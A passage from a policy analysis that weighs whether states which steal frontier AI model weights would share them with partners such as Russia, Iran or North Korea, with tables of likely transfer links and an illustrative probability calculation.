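However, sharing the weights could expose the theft, since each partner that receives a copy adds people who know about it and might talk. Banerjee points out that exposure would harm the thief diplomatically and lead developers to improve their security, so the thief might have only one chance. Losing access matters more for models than for most stolen goods because models become outdated quickly. A state with a spy inside an AI company can expect to steal next year's model as well as this year's, and may value that access more than either copy.

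Distrust is a second obstacle. A model that can find flaws in American software can find them in Chinese software too. If China shared such a model with Russia, it would help the FSB, which calls China an enemy, break into Chinese ministries. Western allies would have the same worry, but the four countries have more reason for it because Chinese hackers have targeted Russian agencies and Russia's Turla took over an Iranian group's servers.

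A state that shared stolen weights might also face consequences for what the recipient did with them. If an Iranian group used a stolen American model to shut down a hospital system in the United States, and investigators traced the model to China, Washington would probably hold China partly responsible. China would find it harder to deny involvement if only China was thought to have the model than if the group had used a Chinese model that anyone can download.

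Finally, a state that passed the weights on would no longer be the only one with them. China would lose more from this than Russia, which has no company near the frontier. Chinese companies compete with American ones to sell AI, so a model that only they could study would have commercial as well as military value.

A state that expects its stolen model to be obsolete in a year may see little harm in sharing it. But it can get most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by waiting until published models have nearly caught up, then sharing the model while doing so still looks generous. States have often treated exploits and equipment this way, passing on older items and keeping the newest. If they do the same with models, many transfers will give the partner little more than it could get from published models.

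### Which links look most likely?

The judgements in this table assume that the first party already has the stolen weights. They do not cover how likely that party is to get them.

| Link | Would the weights pass while they were still ahead? | What the partner would more probably get |
|---|---|---|
| China to Russia | Unlikely, though possible in a crisis | Hosted access or a smaller model |
| China to Iran or North Korea | Very unlikely | Models that anyone can download |
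| Russia to Iran | Unlikely | Intelligence or exploits produced with the model |
| Iran to its proxies | Very unlikely | Network access or stolen data |
| North Korea to a paying buyer | Quite possible | The weights, or a demonstration followed by extortion |
| A recipient to outsiders, by leak or theft | Quite possible, and hard for the giver to prevent | The weights |

China is the state most likely to steal frontier model weights first, because it has large intelligence services, many contractors and a domestic AI industry that could use them. Russia is the partner best able to run a frontier model, and it has something to trade. But there is no public case of China giving Russia even an ordinary exploit, and it would be odd for the two to start with something far more valuable. China's draft export controls also suggest that officials would rather let foreigners use a powerful model online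 than give them a copy. China would be more likely to share the weights if it were fighting the United States over Taiwan, because Russia could demand a lot in return for its help and Beijing would have less to fear from American anger.

Iran and North Korea have less to offer China and a worse record of keeping weapons and hacking tools to themselves. Iran arms groups that have attacked shipping, on which China's trade depends. North Korean hackers steal from almost anyone with cryptocurrency, and the ransomware group Gunra may have received its exploits from them. Neither country has many advanced chips, so China would have to supply the machines as well as the model, and a shipment of machines is much easier to detect than a file transfer. If Beijing only wanted to keep either government friendly, it could use trade.

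Russia is less likely than China to steal AI models, but it has been more willing to help Iran directly. It has shared satellite images, sent captured missiles and, according to several governments' officials, shipped drones. It also has no AI industry to protect. But a stolen American model would be the best model Russia had, and Russia does not have much computing power to run it on, as Banerjee notes. It could not easily spare enough to run a good service for Iran. It would lose less by using the model to answer a few Iranian requests, such as finding a weakness in one company's network, and sending the results. Russian intelligence also knows from Turla's break-in how poorly at least one Iranian group protected its machines.

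Iran has given armed groups missiles and drones, but nobody has shown that it gave a group outside its own services an advanced hacking tool. Model weights would be even less suitable to share, because a militia that assembled enough chips to run a frontier model would also need a building with a large power supply and cooling, which Israel could find and bomb. A front like Handala could use the model without Iran giving it to outsiders, because Handala's operators already work for Iran's intelligence ministry.

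Whether independent armed groups can get frontier models depends partly on how well developers protect those models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which governments slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They say this largely requires security strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state actors but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's work. In such a world, some governments might be able to steal a frontier model, but a group like Hezbollah's hackers could get one only from a government. Whether states pass models on would then matter much more than it does while groups can download models nearly as good.

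North Korea is the exception among the four because it would have less reason to keep a stolen model to itself. It needs money and has few chips, so it could gain more by selling the weights than by running them. It may also be able to get access through the thousands of its workers who hold remote jobs at technology companies under false names, though no one has reported that any of them has gained access to a frontier model.

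Selling the weights would still be difficult. Few buyers could run the model, and those that could would want to test it before paying. North Korea might let a buyer send the model questions first, but it could not convincingly promise not to sell the weights to anyone else, which would lower the price. Even Banerjee's $100 million would be small compared with the roughly $1.5 billion that the FBI says North Korea stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea might do better by threatening to publish the weights unless the developer paid a ransom. If the developer refused, everyone would get them.

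A recipient could also lose the weights without meaning to share them. Both known leaks, Meta's and Mistral's, began with people to whom the developer had given the model, which is some reason to worry about every additional holder. Hacking tools have also escaped their holders' control. EternalBlue leaked from American intelligence, Williams sold his employer's exploits, and Turla copied tools from an Iranian group's machines. If each holder of a stolen model had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be 5 per cent with one holder and about 14 per cent with three. The new holder might be a criminal who publishes the files or a Western intelligence service that tells the developer, and either would expose the original theft.

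### How much the rate and the timing matter

A simple calculation shows how the chance of a harmful transfer depends on two things that nobody knows. One is how willing the thief is to share, expressed as p, the chance that it would pass the weights on in any given year. The other is t, the time in years for which the weights stay ahead of models that anyone can download. A transfer after that gives the recipient little that it couldn't get for free. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance of a transfer that matters is:

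1 − (1 − p)^t

For example, if the yearly chance of sharing is 20 per cent and the lead is six months, the chance that the thief does not share the weights during the lead is √0.8, or about 89 per cent, so the chance that it does is about 11 per cent. The table gives the results for two yearly chances and two leads.

| Yearly chance of transfer | Weights stay ahead for 6 months | Weights stay ahead for 12 months |
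|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | About 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | About 11 per cent | 20 per cent |

All these numbers are invented, because there are no data to establish either rate. No state is known to have stolen frontier model weights, so the share of thefts that lead to a transfer can't be calculated, and the record of states sharing other capabilities is too patchy to supply a figure. In peacetime, the judgements above about China and Russia fit the 2 per cent row better than the 20 per cent row. A North Korean sale could fit the 20 per cent row or be much more likely than that.

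Willingness to share matters more than timing across this range. Doubling the lead roughly doubles the chance, while going from a reluctant thief to a fairly willing one multiplies it by about ten. Evidence about how these governments treat each other would therefore improve the estimate more than another measurement of the gap between open and closed models.

The lead could be longer than that gap suggests. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking, which is close to the six-month column, but it counted from the closed models' release, and a state might steal a model before then. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece argues that the models developers are still testing, or use only internally, are the more serious target. If a state stole a model six months before its release, and open models matched it six months after its release, the lead would last a year.

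A constant yearly chance is also unrealistic. The thief would probably be most reluctant to share in the first months, when the model was furthest ahead and the thief had most to lose, so a consequential transfer would be less likely than the table suggests. But a war might raise a 2 per cent chance to 20 per cent within weeks. The calculation also covers only one thief and one decision to share, leaves out later leaks, and assumes that the theft has already happened. If the chance of theft were one in four, even the 20 per cent in the last cell would fall to 5 per cent.

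### What would change the judgement

The best reason to expect restraint is that none of the four countries is known to have given another a private hacking tool. A well-documented case would weaken that reason considerably, particularly if China had given away a new tool. An internal document or a defector's account would be more convincing than code found in both countries' tools, which could have come from a common supplier or a theft. One such case between Russia and Iran would suggest that a 2 per cent yearly chance is too low for that pair.

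Transfers of hardware could give an earlier warning. If China sent many advanced AI chips to a Russian defence ministry site, or its engineers built a closed data centre for an Iranian service, the recipient would gain the hardware that it lacks most. The recipient might use it for ordinary models, so the transfer would not show that China had also passed on weights, but it would remove one of the main practical reasons to doubt it.

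If Chinese companies stopped publishing strong models, a stolen model would stay ahead of public ones for longer, and China's partners would have more reason to ask for a copy. If frontier models needed fewer chips to run, the change would matter most for Iran and North Korea, because they could use a model they were given without also being sent the machines to run it.

Evidence could also point towards more restraint. China seems to have kept the stolen Anthem records to itself for months, but a comparable case involving weights would be far more informative. For example, investigators might learn years later that a state had stolen a frontier model and that no copy had reached its partners. If they found that a Russian service had been using a stolen model on Chinese machines, the evidence would be mixed, because it would mean that China was willing to share the model's abilities but not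 the weights, even with its most capable partner.
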